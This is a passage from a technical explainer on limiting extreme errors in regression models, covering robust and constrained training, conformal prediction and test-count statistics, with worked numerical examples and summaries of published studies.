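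Bertsimas and Paskov compared this with training on a random subset of the same size. They used ten public datasets and two synthetic ones, and repeated each test with 1,000 random test sets. The table shows the average improvement in test MSE.

| Share of data in the training subset | No penalty | Lasso penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.12% | 10.82% |
| 60% | 10.11% | 5.31% |
| 70% | 5.51% | 3.51% |
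| 80% | 3.23% | 2.15% |
| 90% | 1.00% | 0.31% |

The largest gains probably come in large part from an uneven comparison. A model trained on a random half of the data never uses the other half, while the search for the hardest half uses every example. Bertsimas and Paskov acknowledge that cross-validation is a fairer comparison because it also uses all the data. The improvements over five-fold and ten-fold cross-validation were only 0.75% and 0.43%, respectively.

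Even so, it is surprising that concentrating on the hardest cases did not raise the average error. One possible reason is that the models minimised absolute errors but were tested on squared errors, which favours a method that gives more weight to large errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bertsimas and Paskov report very similar results when they trained on squared errors. Their four performance measures are the MSE, its variation between test sets, and the stability of the coefficients and of the penalty strength. None measures the largest errors, so the study provides little direct evidence about them.

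The hardest subset can also show a modeller where the errors are. In a diabetes dataset with more than 100,000 observations, a decision tree could identify with 90% accuracy which cases belonged to this subset. One group consisted of patients whose past blood-sugar readings had varied widely. But such patients may be unpredictable, in which case giving them extra weight won't improve their predictions much.

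### Inputs missing at the time of prediction

Training data sometimes include an input that will be unavailable when the model is used. For example, a hospital's records may contain the result of a slow test, but a doctor may need a prediction before that result arrives. If the missing value is unusual, the prediction can be badly wrong.

Suppose the outcome equals a hidden quantity z with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model's only input is x = z + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. The linear prediction with the lowest MSE is x/2, with an MSE of 0.5. But when z is 6, its expected squared error is 9.25, because the prediction is on average only half of z. Predicting x itself doubles the MSE to 1, but the error is then just the noise, so the expected squared error is still 1 when z is 6.

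In *Robust Prediction when Features are Missing* (2019), Liu, Zachariah and Stoica call these two predictors optimistic and conservative. In general, the conservative predictor has the lowest MSE among linear predictors whose errors are uncorrelated with the missing input. In the example, it is also the min-max choice if z can take any value, because the error of any other linear predictor grows without limit as z does.

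Their robust predictor mixes the two sets of coefficients:

w(x) = (1 − p(x)) × w_optimistic + p(x) × w_conservative,

where p(x) is the estimated probability that the missing input is an outlier, given the inputs that are available. To estimate it, the method first predicts the missing input from the others. It then fits a curve to the training data that relates the size of this prediction to how often the missing input really was an outlier.

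Liu and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with three available inputs and one missing, heavy-tailed input. They counted values of the missing input beyond about 5.5 as outliers, about 1.2% of cases. They also predicted daily nitrogen-oxide pollution from earlier pollution and ozone readings, with the same day's ozone level missing. In that test, they counted ozone levels more than about 1.8 standard deviations from the mean as outliers. The table compares both predictors with the optimistic one, using 1,000 synthetic training examples and 28 days of earlier air readings.

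| Data | Predictor | MSE in ordinary cases | MSE in outlying cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Conservative | +103% | −87% |
| Synthetic | Robust | +30% | −71% |
| Air quality | Conservative | +3.5% | −24.7% |
| Air quality | Robust | +0.4% | −11.4% |

On the synthetic data, the robust predictor kept most of the conservative predictor's protection while adding less than a third as much error in ordinary cases. On the air-quality data, it kept less than half of the protection but added almost no error in ordinary cases. Someone who cares mainly about outlying days might still prefer the conservative predictor there, since it cuts the outlying MSE by a quarter and raises the error in ordinary cases by only 3.5%.

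The method relies on the available inputs to help predict outliers. If they don't help, p(x) is the same for every case and the predictor is a fixed compromise. The method also needs enough outliers in the training data to estimate p(x), so Liu and colleagues used a looser definition of an outlier for the air-quality data.

### Choosing the size of the set

An uncertainty set of size zero gives ordinary training. Enlarging the set lowers the worst-case loss but raises the average loss on the recorded data. The first increases in size raise that average loss only slightly. In the four-point example, raising ρ from 0 to 0.7 adds 0.06 to the RMSE on the recorded data, while raising it from 1.5 to 2 adds 0.62.

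For input errors, the size ρ has a physical meaning. If a thermometer is accurate to half a degree, its ρ is at most 0.5. When no strict limit is known, Xu and colleagues suggest choosing a limit that the errors will exceed only with a small, stated probability. If the modeller knows only the mean and variance of the errors, the method uses the highest probability of exceeding the limit that is consistent with them.

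For a set of distributions, a natural aim is to make the radius large enough that the set contains the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. Then, with the same probability, the worst-case average loss over the set is at least as high as the true average loss. This guarantee covers only the average loss, so individual errors can still be much larger.

With many variables, such a radius can be far too large to be useful. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the required Wasserstein radius shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of data points and d is the number of dimensions. Halving the radius takes 2ᵈ times as much data, or about 1,000 times as much in ten dimensions. To address this, the paper uses knowledge of how the variables cause one another to break the problem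 into independent parts and rule out many implausible distributions.

Other recent work lets the radius vary with the circumstances. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict a high quantile of its own forecast error and uses that as the radius, so the set grows when forecasts are less reliable. The training objective includes separate terms to keep the radius from growing needlessly and from collapsing. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that the smallest radius that is reliable in every situation is a quantile of the distance between the predicted distribution and the true one. A learned radius only approximates this quantile, so the method corrects it using held-out data.

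Like both of these papers, *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) concerns decisions, but it is also relevant to regression. In its purchasing problem, each unit bought in advance costs 1 and each unit of shortage costs 20. The method tries several radii and checks how often the actual cost on validation data stays within the worst-case cost it calculated. If no radius reaches the target frequency, the method keeps doubling the largest one until it does.

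A modeller who wants protection against extreme errors should choose the radius using a measure of the tail of the error distribution, or of how often the promised bound holds. The more familiar approach, picking the radius with the lowest average validation loss, selects for average performance and could favour a radius of zero even when extreme errors are the main concern.

### Are worst-case sets too cautious?

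According to *Robust Least Squares Methods Under Bounded Data Uncertainties* (2013), worst-case least squares usually gives unsatisfactory results on average. The four-point example shows why, since its RMSE rises from 1.5 to 4.5 only if all the input errors line up with the residuals. Input errors with the same root mean square that are unrelated to the residuals typically raise the RMSE to only about 3.4. With thousands of examples, independent errors would almost never line up.

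One response is to exclude implausible combinations from the set. Xu and colleagues, for example, describe sets in which only a limited number of input variables can be corrupted at once. Bertsimas and Ma (2023), in *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty*, go further and replace the maximum over the set with an average. With one input, the squared residual after an input error δ is

(r − βδ)² = r² − 2rβδ + β²δ².

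If positive and negative errors are equally likely, the middle term averages to zero. This leaves the ordinary squared residual plus β² times the average of δ², which is exactly ridge regression. If each input error is equally likely to take any value between −ρ and ρ, the average of δ² is ρ²/3.

The next table applies this to the four points, where each input can be off by up to 1.5, independently of the others. The average RMSE is the square root of the average MSE over all such errors.

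| Method | Slope | RMSE on recorded data | Average RMSE | Worst-case RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2 | 1.50 | 2.29 | 4.33 |
| Averaging | 1.79 | 1.59 | 2.22 | 4.22 |
| Worst case | 1.45 | 2.04 | 2.39 | 4.16 |

The objection is justified here because averaging achieves most of the reduction in worst-case RMSE and also lowers the average. The worst-case method lowers the worst-case RMSE by only another 0.06 and has a higher average RMSE than least squares.

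Bertsimas and Ma tested both methods on ten public datasets, to which they added artificial errors of known size. Averaging gave a test MSE 0.4–0.9% lower than the worst-case method. The small difference is unsurprising because both methods in this test shrink the coefficients in the same way and differ mainly in how much. The comparison used only the MSE, which averaging is designed to reduce, so it can't show which method better prevents extreme errors.

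Averaging over the possible input errors gives up the worst-case guarantee, because it allows a large loss under some of them as long as they are rare enough. Ordinary MSE training has the same weakness with rare examples. This is acceptable if the input errors are independent and occur by chance. It is much riskier if something can make them systematic, such as a badly calibrated instrument that shifts every reading in the same direction, or an optimiser that searches for inputs where the model's errors make its predictions look favourable.

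## Training to a stated error limit

Before training a model, engineers often know how large an error they can tolerate. A controller might tolerate errors of up to 0.1, or a customer might accept one prediction in 10,000 that is off by more than 5. With CVaR or a tilted loss, engineers have to choose a fraction or a tilt, train the model, and then measure the errors. Bemporad's search uses a threshold only to decide when to stop. Engineers can instead make the error limit, τ, a constraint in the training problem and look for the model with the lowest MSE among those that meet it.

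### The price of a tighter limit

For the five values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, a constant prediction c between 0 and 5 has a maximum error of 10 − c and an MSE of 16 + (c − 2)². Limiting the maximum error to τ therefore requires c to be at least 10 − τ. If τ is 8 or more, the mean, 2, meets the limit. If τ is between 5 and 8, the best choice is the smallest constant allowed, c = 10 − τ, and the MSE is 16 + (8 − τ)².

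| Error limit τ | Best constant | MSE | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 17 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 6 |

No constant meets a limit below 5, because 0 and 10 are 10 apart.

The last column comes from a standard method for problems with limits. It adds the amount by which c breaks the limit to the objective, multiplied by a number λ called the Lagrange multiplier:

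16 + (c − 2)² + λ(10 − c − τ).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to c is zero, so λ = 2(c − 2). Substituting c = 10 − τ gives λ = 16 − 2τ.

The multiplier is also the rate at which the lowest possible MSE, 16 + (8 − τ)², rises as τ falls. At τ = 7, lowering the limit by 0.1 adds about 0.2 to the MSE, and at τ = 6 it adds about 0.4. At τ = 5, the multiplier of 6 gives only the rate at which the MSE starts to fall as the limit is loosened, because a tighter limit is impossible to meet.

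### Four ways to write the requirement

A hard limit requires |rᵢ| ≤ τ for every training example. For a linear model, this gives two linear inequalities per example, as in minimax regression, except that τ is fixed and the objective is the MSE. Standard solvers can find the exact optimum. But a single false record can distort the whole fit or make the limit impossible to meet.

The error limit has three softer versions. The first limits the CVaR of the errors, the second limits the exceedance probability (the share of errors above τ), and the third penalises the part of each error above τ. The table applies the original limit and the three softer versions to the five values with τ = 6. The CVaR and exceedance limits concern the worst 20% of cases.

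| Training problem | Best constant | Maximum error | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise MSE with every error at most 6 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Minimise MSE with the worst 20% of errors averaging at most 6 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Minimise MSE with at most 20% of errors above 6 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Minimise MSE plus 2 × the total excess above 6 | 3 | 7 | 17 |

The limit on the exceedance probability changes nothing here, because it allows one error in five to be above 6 and the mean has only one. Like a quantile, this limit does not depend on how far above 6 the allowed error is.

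The penalty leaves an error of 7 because its weight, 2, is below the limit's Lagrange multiplier, 4. At any weight of 4 or more, the best constant is exactly 4. If the penalty used the square of the excess instead, the maximum error would approach 6 as the weight increased, without reaching it. A weight of 9 gives 6.2 and a weight of 99 gives 6.02.

### Penalising only the excess

The penalty on the excess is best known from support vector regression, which uses it in place of squared error. The ε-insensitive loss is

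max(|r| − ε, 0),

so errors up to ε cost nothing and larger ones cost their excess. Support vector regression minimises the sum of these losses plus a penalty on large coefficients. Examples with errors below ε have no effect on the fit, which depends only on the remaining examples, the support vectors. Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Learning*, trace such losses back at least to a 1998 book by Vladimir Vapnik.

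The loss does not enforce ε as a limit on the error. For the five values with ε = 4 and no penalty on coefficients, the best constant is 4, which leaves an error of 6 on the value 10. Raising the constant further would reduce that error but push the other four above ε at the same rate, so the total loss would rise. With ε = 1, the best constant is 1 and the largest error is 9. As ε shrinks to zero, the loss becomes the absolute error and the best constant becomes the median. A small ε therefore gives a method closer to robust statistics than to robust optimisation.

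### Why the exceedance probability is hard to limit

"At most one error in 10,000 above τ" is a chance constraint, a limit that must hold with a stated probability. It is equivalent to a limit on a quantile of the error, here the 99.99% quantile, as Alcántara and Ruiz (2022) point out in *On data-driven chance constraint learning for mixed-integer optimization problems*.

A small change to the model usually leaves the number of errors above τ unchanged, so the gradient of their share is zero and gradient descent has no direction to follow. An exact method has to decide which examples may break the limit. Alcántara and Ruiz describe the usual formulation, which adds a yes-or-no variable for each example. If 100 of 10,000 examples may have errors above τ, there are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose them.

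One way around this is to replace the count with a smooth curve. *Clinical DVH metrics as a loss function for 3D dose prediction* (Gao, Staring and Dankers, 2026) does this for a network that predicts the radiation dose at each point in a patient's head and neck. One of the clinic's rules depends on a count, requiring at least 98% of the target volume to receive at least 95% of the prescribed dose. The paper replaces the step from "too low" to "enough" at the threshold T with the logistic curve 1/(1 + exp(−α(d − T))), where d is the dose and α sets the steepness.

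A steeper curve gives a more accurate count, but its gradient approaches zero away from the threshold. Suppose 1% of points are within 1 gray (the unit of dose) of the threshold, and the approximate share must be within one percentage point of the true share. The error bound that Gao and colleagues derive then requires a steepness, α, of about 5.3. At that value, a point 3 grays below the threshold has about one two-millionth of the gradient of a point at the threshold. They therefore recommend the smallest α that is accurate enough.

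Gao and colleagues trained on 137 patients and tested on 37 treated later. Adding the clinical measures to a loss based on mean absolute error cut the average discrepancy in the target measures from 1.544 to 0.491 percentage points. They report that the predictions also met all the clinic's mandatory limits.

Applying the same curve to regression errors has a drawback, because each example influences the fit most when its error is near τ and hardly at all when its error is much larger. Training therefore concentrates on borderline cases and does little to correct the worst ones, much as a β-divergence gives outliers little weight.

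Limiting CVaR avoids counting the errors above τ. CVaR is never below the quantile at the same level, so a model whose worst 1% of errors average at most τ has at most 1% of its errors above τ. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula turns the CVaR limit into a single inequality that gradient methods can handle. Alcántara and Ruiz note that this limit is more conservative than limiting the count directly. If the errors are Gaussian, a model that just meets the CVaR limit has only about 0.4% of its errors above τ, rather than the permitted 1%, and heavier tails reduce that share further.

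The extra strictness is useful if very large errors do more harm than slight breaches, since the CVaR limit also restricts how far errors exceed τ on average. But for very rare failures, it can become a hard limit on every training error. With 10,000 training examples, the worst one in 10,000 is a single example, so keeping its error within τ keeps all the others within τ too.

### Training a neural network with multipliers

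For neural networks, which standard solvers can't handle, the usual approach is to train the network and the multipliers together:

1. Give each training example a multiplier of zero.
2. Compute the losses on a batch of examples.
3. For each example in the batch, add a small step size times (loss − limit) to its multiplier. If the result is negative, set it to zero.
4. Take a gradient step on the MSE plus the sum of each loss times its multiplier.
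5. Repeat from step 2.

If the loss is the squared error, the limit is τ². Multipliers rise for examples that exceed the limit and fall for those that meet it, so training gradually gives more weight to the examples that are hardest to fit. The only overhead is storing and updating one number per example.

The example with five values limits the error on the 10 to 6, uses a step size of 1 and recomputes the best constant c in each round. Over the first four rounds, the multiplier is 0, 2, 3 and 3.5, and the constant is 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75. Both converge to 4, which is the exact solution.

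Ramirez and colleagues leave out the MSE, so any network that meets the limit on every training example is acceptable. Once an example is safely within the limit, its multiplier falls towards zero and training stops fitting it more closely. They argue that this can prevent overfitting.

The multipliers also help identify examples that were difficult to fit, even if the network eventually fitted them. In a dataset of faces labelled with ages, examples with large multipliers and small final errors included an unusually old person, a blurred photograph, and the same person with two different recorded ages. The unusually old person may be the kind of case an error limit should protect, but the conflicting records need correcting.

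### What the theory guarantees

*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) studies training with limits on average losses, such as the average loss for each group. It proves that solving for the multipliers on training data can produce a model that, with high probability, nearly meets every limit on new data from the same distribution. The amount by which the model may exceed a limit shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of examples for that limit.

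The best value of the training problem is also close to the lowest average loss possible under the limits. The gap between them is at most

(1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ),

where ζ is the largest sampling error, ν measures how far the network falls short of a more flexible class of functions, and M is the Lipschitz constant of the losses. Δ is the size of the multipliers, so a tight limit with a high price weakens this part of the guarantee.

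The theorem requires bounded losses and at least one model that meets every limit by some margin. It also assumes that the solver finds the best network for each set of multipliers. In practice, people alternate small updates to the network and the multipliers. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) reports good results from alternating but notes that the convergence guarantee no longer applies.

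A more important restriction is that the limits apply to averages. If each example has its own limit, N is 1 for every limit, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee about individual errors on new inputs. The exceedance probability is the average of a quantity that is 1 for errors above τ and 0 for errors below it, but the jump at τ violates the Lipschitz condition. A CVaR limit can satisfy that condition if the errors are bounded. However, the CVaR formula divides by the share of worst cases, so for the worst one in 10,000, M is 10,000 and the bound is likely to be useless.

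### When no model can meet the limit

If two examples have identical inputs but outcomes more than 2τ apart, no model can predict both to within τ. Searching for such pairs before training is worthwhile, because finding one shows that the limit is impossible to meet.

Otherwise, the main sign of an impossible limit is that some multipliers keep growing while the same examples stay above the limit. With a limit of 4 on all five values, the 10 requires a constant of at least 6, while the zeros require one of at most 4. With small steps, the constant settles at 4.4. In every round, the multiplier on the 10 then grows by 1.6 times the step size, and the multiplier on each zero by 0.4 times. In a neural network, such growth can make training unstable. A network that is too small or badly trained can produce the same pattern, so growing multipliers don't prove that the limit is impossible.

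In *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro (2024) trained a network to predict exchange rates 720 steps ahead, with the same limit on the average squared error at each step. The network exceeded the limit from step 341 onwards, and the multipliers for the later steps grew large without reducing the errors. In another case, a network met the limits on the training data, but its errors on the test data hardly changed.

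A common remedy is to let the limit for example i rise by an amount uᵢ, called slack, at a cost of (α/2)uᵢ². The cheapest slack is exactly the excess over the limit, so the cost becomes

(α/2) × max(lossᵢ − limit, 0)².

This is the squared version of the penalty on the excess. Each multiplier now levels off at α times the excess instead of growing indefinitely. For the five values, with a limit of 4 on the absolute errors and no MSE term, the best constant is again 4.4. The zeros exceed the limit by 0.4 and the 10 by 1.6.

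In forecasting, a limit that loosens with distance into the future may work better than a constant one. Hounie and colleagues tested this on electricity consumption. For one network predicting 96 steps ahead, the test MSE was 0.178 with no limits, 0.182 with a constant limit, and 0.170 with limits that grew exponentially.

### Results on age prediction

Ramirez and colleagues trained a network on 4,438 photographs to predict people's ages, measured in standard deviations. The table shows their results, averaged over five random seeds, for a limit of 0.02 on the squared error.

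| Training method | Largest squared error, training | MSE, test | Largest squared error, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MSE | 0.37 | 0.417 | 11.1 |
| Hard limit | 1.26 | 0.399 | 15.1 |
| Slack, α = 1 | 0.44 | 0.387 | 9.7 |
| Slack, α = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.409 | 10.5 |
| Slack, α = 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.433 | 10.7 |
| Slack, α = 0.001 | 1.52 | 0.392 | 12.2 |
| Slack, α = 0.0001 | 1.38 | 0.381 | 11.2 |

None of the methods met the limit, even on the training data, and the largest test errors were hundreds of times larger than the limit. The hard limit increased the largest error on both datasets. Slack with α = 1 cut the largest squared error on the test set by 13%, but this is weak evidence of an improvement because the results varied by about 1 between seeds, and another set of ordinary runs in the same paper averaged 10.3 instead of 11.1.

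In theory, α should make no difference here, because it multiplies the whole objective and does not change which network is best. The differences must come from how training proceeds. Ramirez and colleagues also tried minimising the squared excess directly, without multipliers, which is mathematically the same problem. This gave a test MSE of 0.57, much worse than ordinary training or training with multipliers.

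The expected trade-off was much clearer in the image-classification experiment, where the loss is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. With a limit of zero and α = 0.001, the largest test loss fell from 12.8 to 7.2, while the average rose only from 0.298 to 0.309. Loosening the limit to 0.51 at the same α reduced the largest loss further, to 5.3, but more than doubled the average, to 0.646.

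### Choosing a setting by trial

An engineer can also meet a stated limit by training several models with different CVaR fractions, tilts or penalty weights. The engineer measures each model's RMSE and tail errors on validation data, then picks the model with the lowest RMSE among those that meet the limit.

For the five values, each of these settings can lead to the constant 4, which meets a limit of 6. That constant is the best choice when training averages the worst 50% of the squared errors, uses a tilt of 0.049, or puts a penalty of 4 on the maximum error. These numbers are hard to guess from the limit, so a sweep is necessary.

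A sweep can also miss the best model. Suppose a network can end up in one of three states, with the errors below, and the limit is 7.

| Model | MSE | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 2 |

B has the lowest MSE of the models that meet the limit. But if training minimises the MSE plus w times the maximum error, A has the lowest total when w is below 0.5 and C has the lowest when w is above 0.5, and no weight gives B the lowest total. Chamon and colleagues warn that with non-convex problems such as neural networks, fixed weights may not produce any model that meets the limits. In this example, penalising only the part of the maximum error above 7 solves the problem, because B then has no penalty and has the lowest total whenever w is above 1.

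Sweeps can also make a method look better than it is. Hounie and colleagues tried six limits for each of 288 combinations of network, dataset and forecast length, and reported the best one. On average, the test MSE fell by 4.47% and its variation across the forecast by 3.47%. Some of this small gain may come from having six attempts. An engineer who picks the best of several models should measure its errors again on data not used to choose it.

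### Limits on outputs

An error limit restricts the distance between the prediction and the true value, while an output limit restricts only the prediction, for example by requiring a predicted concentration to be between 0 and 100%. Output limits are much easier to guarantee because checking them doesn't require the true value.

One method is to choose a final layer with a limited range. Berzal lists the common options: the logistic function gives outputs between 0 and 1, the hyperbolic tangent between −1 and 1, and softplus only positive outputs. Scaling and shifting the logistic function produces any other finite range.

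Another method is clipping, which replaces any prediction below the range with its lower end and any prediction above it with its upper end. If the true value is within the range, clipping can't increase the error, because it moves the prediction towards every value in the range. Clipping is best applied after training, because a clipped output has a gradient of zero, so the network can't learn from it.

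Clipping limits the maximum error to the width of the range, which may be far more than an application can tolerate. Suppose the strength of a type of concrete is always between 0 and 100 megapascals, and a model predicts 450 for a batch whose true strength is 30. Clipping changes the prediction to 100 and cuts the error from 420 to 70. The prediction is still dangerously wrong, and the error is harder to spot because 100 is a possible strength.

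Alcántara and Ruiz instead consider decisions that require the true outcome to stay below some value k. If a model predicts exactly k and its errors are symmetric, the true outcome will be above k half the time. They therefore train the model to predict a high quantile of the outcome and require that quantile to be below k.

### Bounded models of chaotic systems

In a chaotic system such as the weather, paths from almost identical starting points separate exponentially, although many such systems stay within a bounded region. A network that predicts each step from the last can match the data for a while, then drift until its values grow without limit. *New approach enables physically consistent AI models of chaotic systems* (Chandler, November 2026) reported that MIT researchers had found a way to guarantee that the network's values stay bounded.

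The same researchers, Tang, Sapsis and Azizan (2024), in *Learning Chaotic Dynamics with Embedded Dissipativity*, describe how such a network works. It predicts the rate of change of the system's state, x. During training it also learns an energy-like function V(x), which grows in every direction away from a central point, and an energy level c. A final layer then makes the smallest change to the predicted rate that ensures

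dV/dt ≤ c − V.

Whenever V is above c, its excess over c shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ᵗ. Every path therefore enters the region where V is at most c or gets arbitrarily close to it, and any path that enters the region stays there.

With a single variable, V = x² and c = 1, the energy at x = 3 is 9 and changes at 6 times the rate of change of x. The condition requires x to change at a rate of at most −8/6, or about −1.33. If the network predicts a rate of 2, which would move x further from zero, the final layer changes it to −1.33. The layer leaves a prediction of −2 unchanged because it already meets the condition.

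Tang and colleagues tested this on a five-variable version of Lorenz 96, a simplified model of the atmosphere. Over 50,000 steps, an ordinary network's predictions grew without limit, but the predictions of the network with the extra layer stayed bounded.

Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2025), in *ECO*, extend the guarantee to networks that predict whole fields, such as the flow of a fluid. They compared the predictions' long-run statistics with the true ones on three measures in each of nine set-ups. The bounded model was closer to the truth in 26 of the 27 comparisons. The exception was one measure for a mildly turbulent flow, on which the ordinary network was already accurate, with a discrepancy of 0.042 against the bounded model's 0.044. For a more turbulent flow, where the ordinary network's predictions grew without limit, the bounded model reduced the discrepancy on the same measure from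 1.53 to 0.0035.

None of this limits the error at a particular time. If the gap between two paths grows as eᵗ, a starting error of one millionth reaches 1 after about 14 units of time. Making the starting error a thousand times smaller delays this by only about 7 units. After that, the predicted and true states can be on opposite sides of the bounded region.

A model can match a variable's long-run statistics perfectly and still predict individual values inaccurately. Suppose the variable has variance σ², and the model's path has the right mean and variance but is no longer correlated with the true path. The model's MSE is 2σ², twice that of a model that always predicts the mean.

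## Checking whether an error limit holds

A model can meet an error limit on its training data by memorising the answers. A lookup table that stores every training example has no training error, yet it is useless on any other input. Large neural networks can do something similar. In the age-prediction experiment, the largest squared error after ordinary training was about 30 times as high on the test photographs as on the training photographs. So however the engineer imposed the limit during training, they still need to check it on new inputs.

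Random testing and conformal prediction give an upper bound on how often errors exceed a given size. Formal verification gives an upper bound on the size of every error in a stated domain, but it requires detailed knowledge of the true function and can become very slow as the number of input variables grows. A model that breaks the limit on some inputs may still be useful if the system passes doubtful inputs to a slower, exact method.

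### How many tests are enough

Suppose an engineer tests a model on n random inputs and every error is within the limit τ. If the exceedance probability is p, each test has a chance of 1 − p of staying within the limit, so the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the upper limit is about 3/n. Thus 3,000 clean tests support the claim that fewer than one prediction in 1,000 has an error above τ. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. If the exceedance probability were one in 1,000 or more, all 3,000 tests would be clean at most 5% of the time.

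| Exceedance probability to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same rule, 3/n, to surgeons who have seen no complications in more than 30 patients. For smaller samples, Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use the exact formula. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug permanently lose some hearing. If none of seven patients who also take a protective treatment have this hearing loss, the upper limit on the rate with the treatment is 28% at 90% confidence. That is only slightly below 31%, so seven tests without a failure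 can't support a much stronger claim.

If some tests break the limit, the Clopper–Pearson bound replaces 3/n. This bound is the violation probability p at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that few violations or fewer. Ruling out a violation rate of one in 1,000 takes about 4,750 tests if one breaks the limit and about 6,300 if two do. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) gives an example in which 10 of 100 tests break the limit, so the exceedance probability is at most 30.45% with 99.9999% confidence. The engineer should fix the number of tests in advance, because testing until the result looks good gives the model several chances to pass.

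All these calculations assume that the tests are independent and that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Three thousand snapshots taken moments apart in one simulation are nearly identical, so they count as far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. If an optimiser chooses the inputs once the model is in use, tests on random inputs may be a poor guide to the errors it will find.

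Using the test set to improve the model also makes the result unreliable. If an engineer adds the failed tests to the training data and repeats the test, the model may pass because it has memorised those cases. Using the test set to choose between models has a similar effect. A model with an exceedance probability of one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If an engineer tries 20 such models and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

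The safest remedy is to test the final model on a fresh test set. If the 20 models are fixed in advance, the engineer can instead divide the 5% chance of a false pass among them, which raises the requirement to about 6,000 clean tests per model. This correction does not cover a model that the engineer adjusts after seeing earlier results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a way to reuse test data in that case. It uses differential privacy to limit how much each test result can reveal about any single example.

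### Conformal prediction

Random testing starts with an error limit and estimates how often errors exceed it. Conformal prediction starts with an acceptable frequency and finds a limit to match. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Divide the data at random into a training set and a calibration set of n examples.
2. Train the model on the training set only.
3. Compute the error |y − f(x)| on every calibration example and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
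4. Choose an acceptable share of misses, α. Let q be the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α) in the list, rounding the position up.
5. For each new input x, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 999 calibration examples and α = 5%, q is the 950th smallest error. The interval will contain the true value for a new input with a probability of at least 95% if the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. If all 1,000 errors are ranked from smallest to largest, the new error is then equally likely to take any place, and it is larger than q only if it takes one of the last 50.

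*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this argument works for any model, though a bad one produces wide intervals. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) suggests using more than half of the data for training when the fitting procedure is complex, since a more accurate model tends to give narrower intervals. The guarantee does depend on the data, and *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) stresses that the calibration errors must be representative of the errors the model makes in use.

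If q is no larger than the engineer's stated limit τ, errors above τ should occur with a probability of at most α. This probability is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn, so the probability for a particular set may be higher. With 999 examples and α = 0.1%, q is the largest calibration error, and a new error exceeds it with an average probability of one in 1,000. An upper limit on this probability that holds with 95% confidence is about three in 1,000, because some calibration sets happen to contain no large errors.

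Because q is a quantile of the calibration errors, the guarantee also doesn't limit how far an error can exceed q. In the example with α = 5%, q would stay the same even if the 49 largest calibration errors were a million times larger.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the misses are spread evenly across inputs. If a rare type of input makes up 2% of cases, the intervals could miss every one of them and still contain 95% of the true values overall. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) attributes part of this problem to the interval having the same width for every input. The paper proposes training models of a lower and an upper quantile of the outcome, then using the calibration set to adjust the distance between them. The interval can then be wider where outcomes vary more, but the guarantee still concerns the average frequency of misses.

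### The size of rare errors

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics concerned with the tails of distributions, can estimate errors beyond the observed range. For many distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has two parameters. Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, fitted this distribution to the largest errors of a network that prices American put options, which give the holder the right to sell a stock at a fixed price. They used 100 test sets of 100,000 contracts each and treated prices from a slow numerical method as the true values.

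The fit to a single test set gave good estimates just beyond the threshold. It put the average of the errors above 0.33 cents at 0.36 cents, close to the average from all 100 test sets combined. Its estimates of the probability of exceeding a given error were accurate from 0.25% down to about 0.01%. Below that they became unreliable because the estimate of the largest possible error was too uncertain. A probability of 0.01% corresponds to only ten errors in a test set of 100,000 cases, and counting those would also have given a rough estimate.

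A deliberate search can find much larger errors than random tests do. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, simulated optical processors that carry out part of a neural network's calculations. Each processor had 32 physical settings, such as the alignment of a lens, that could vary within a stated tolerance. For each of 120 trained models, they tested 1,000 random combinations of settings and also searched for the combination that gave the highest average error. For every model, the search found a worse combination than any of the random ones, with an average error 1.06 to 2.71 times as large as the highest from the random tests.

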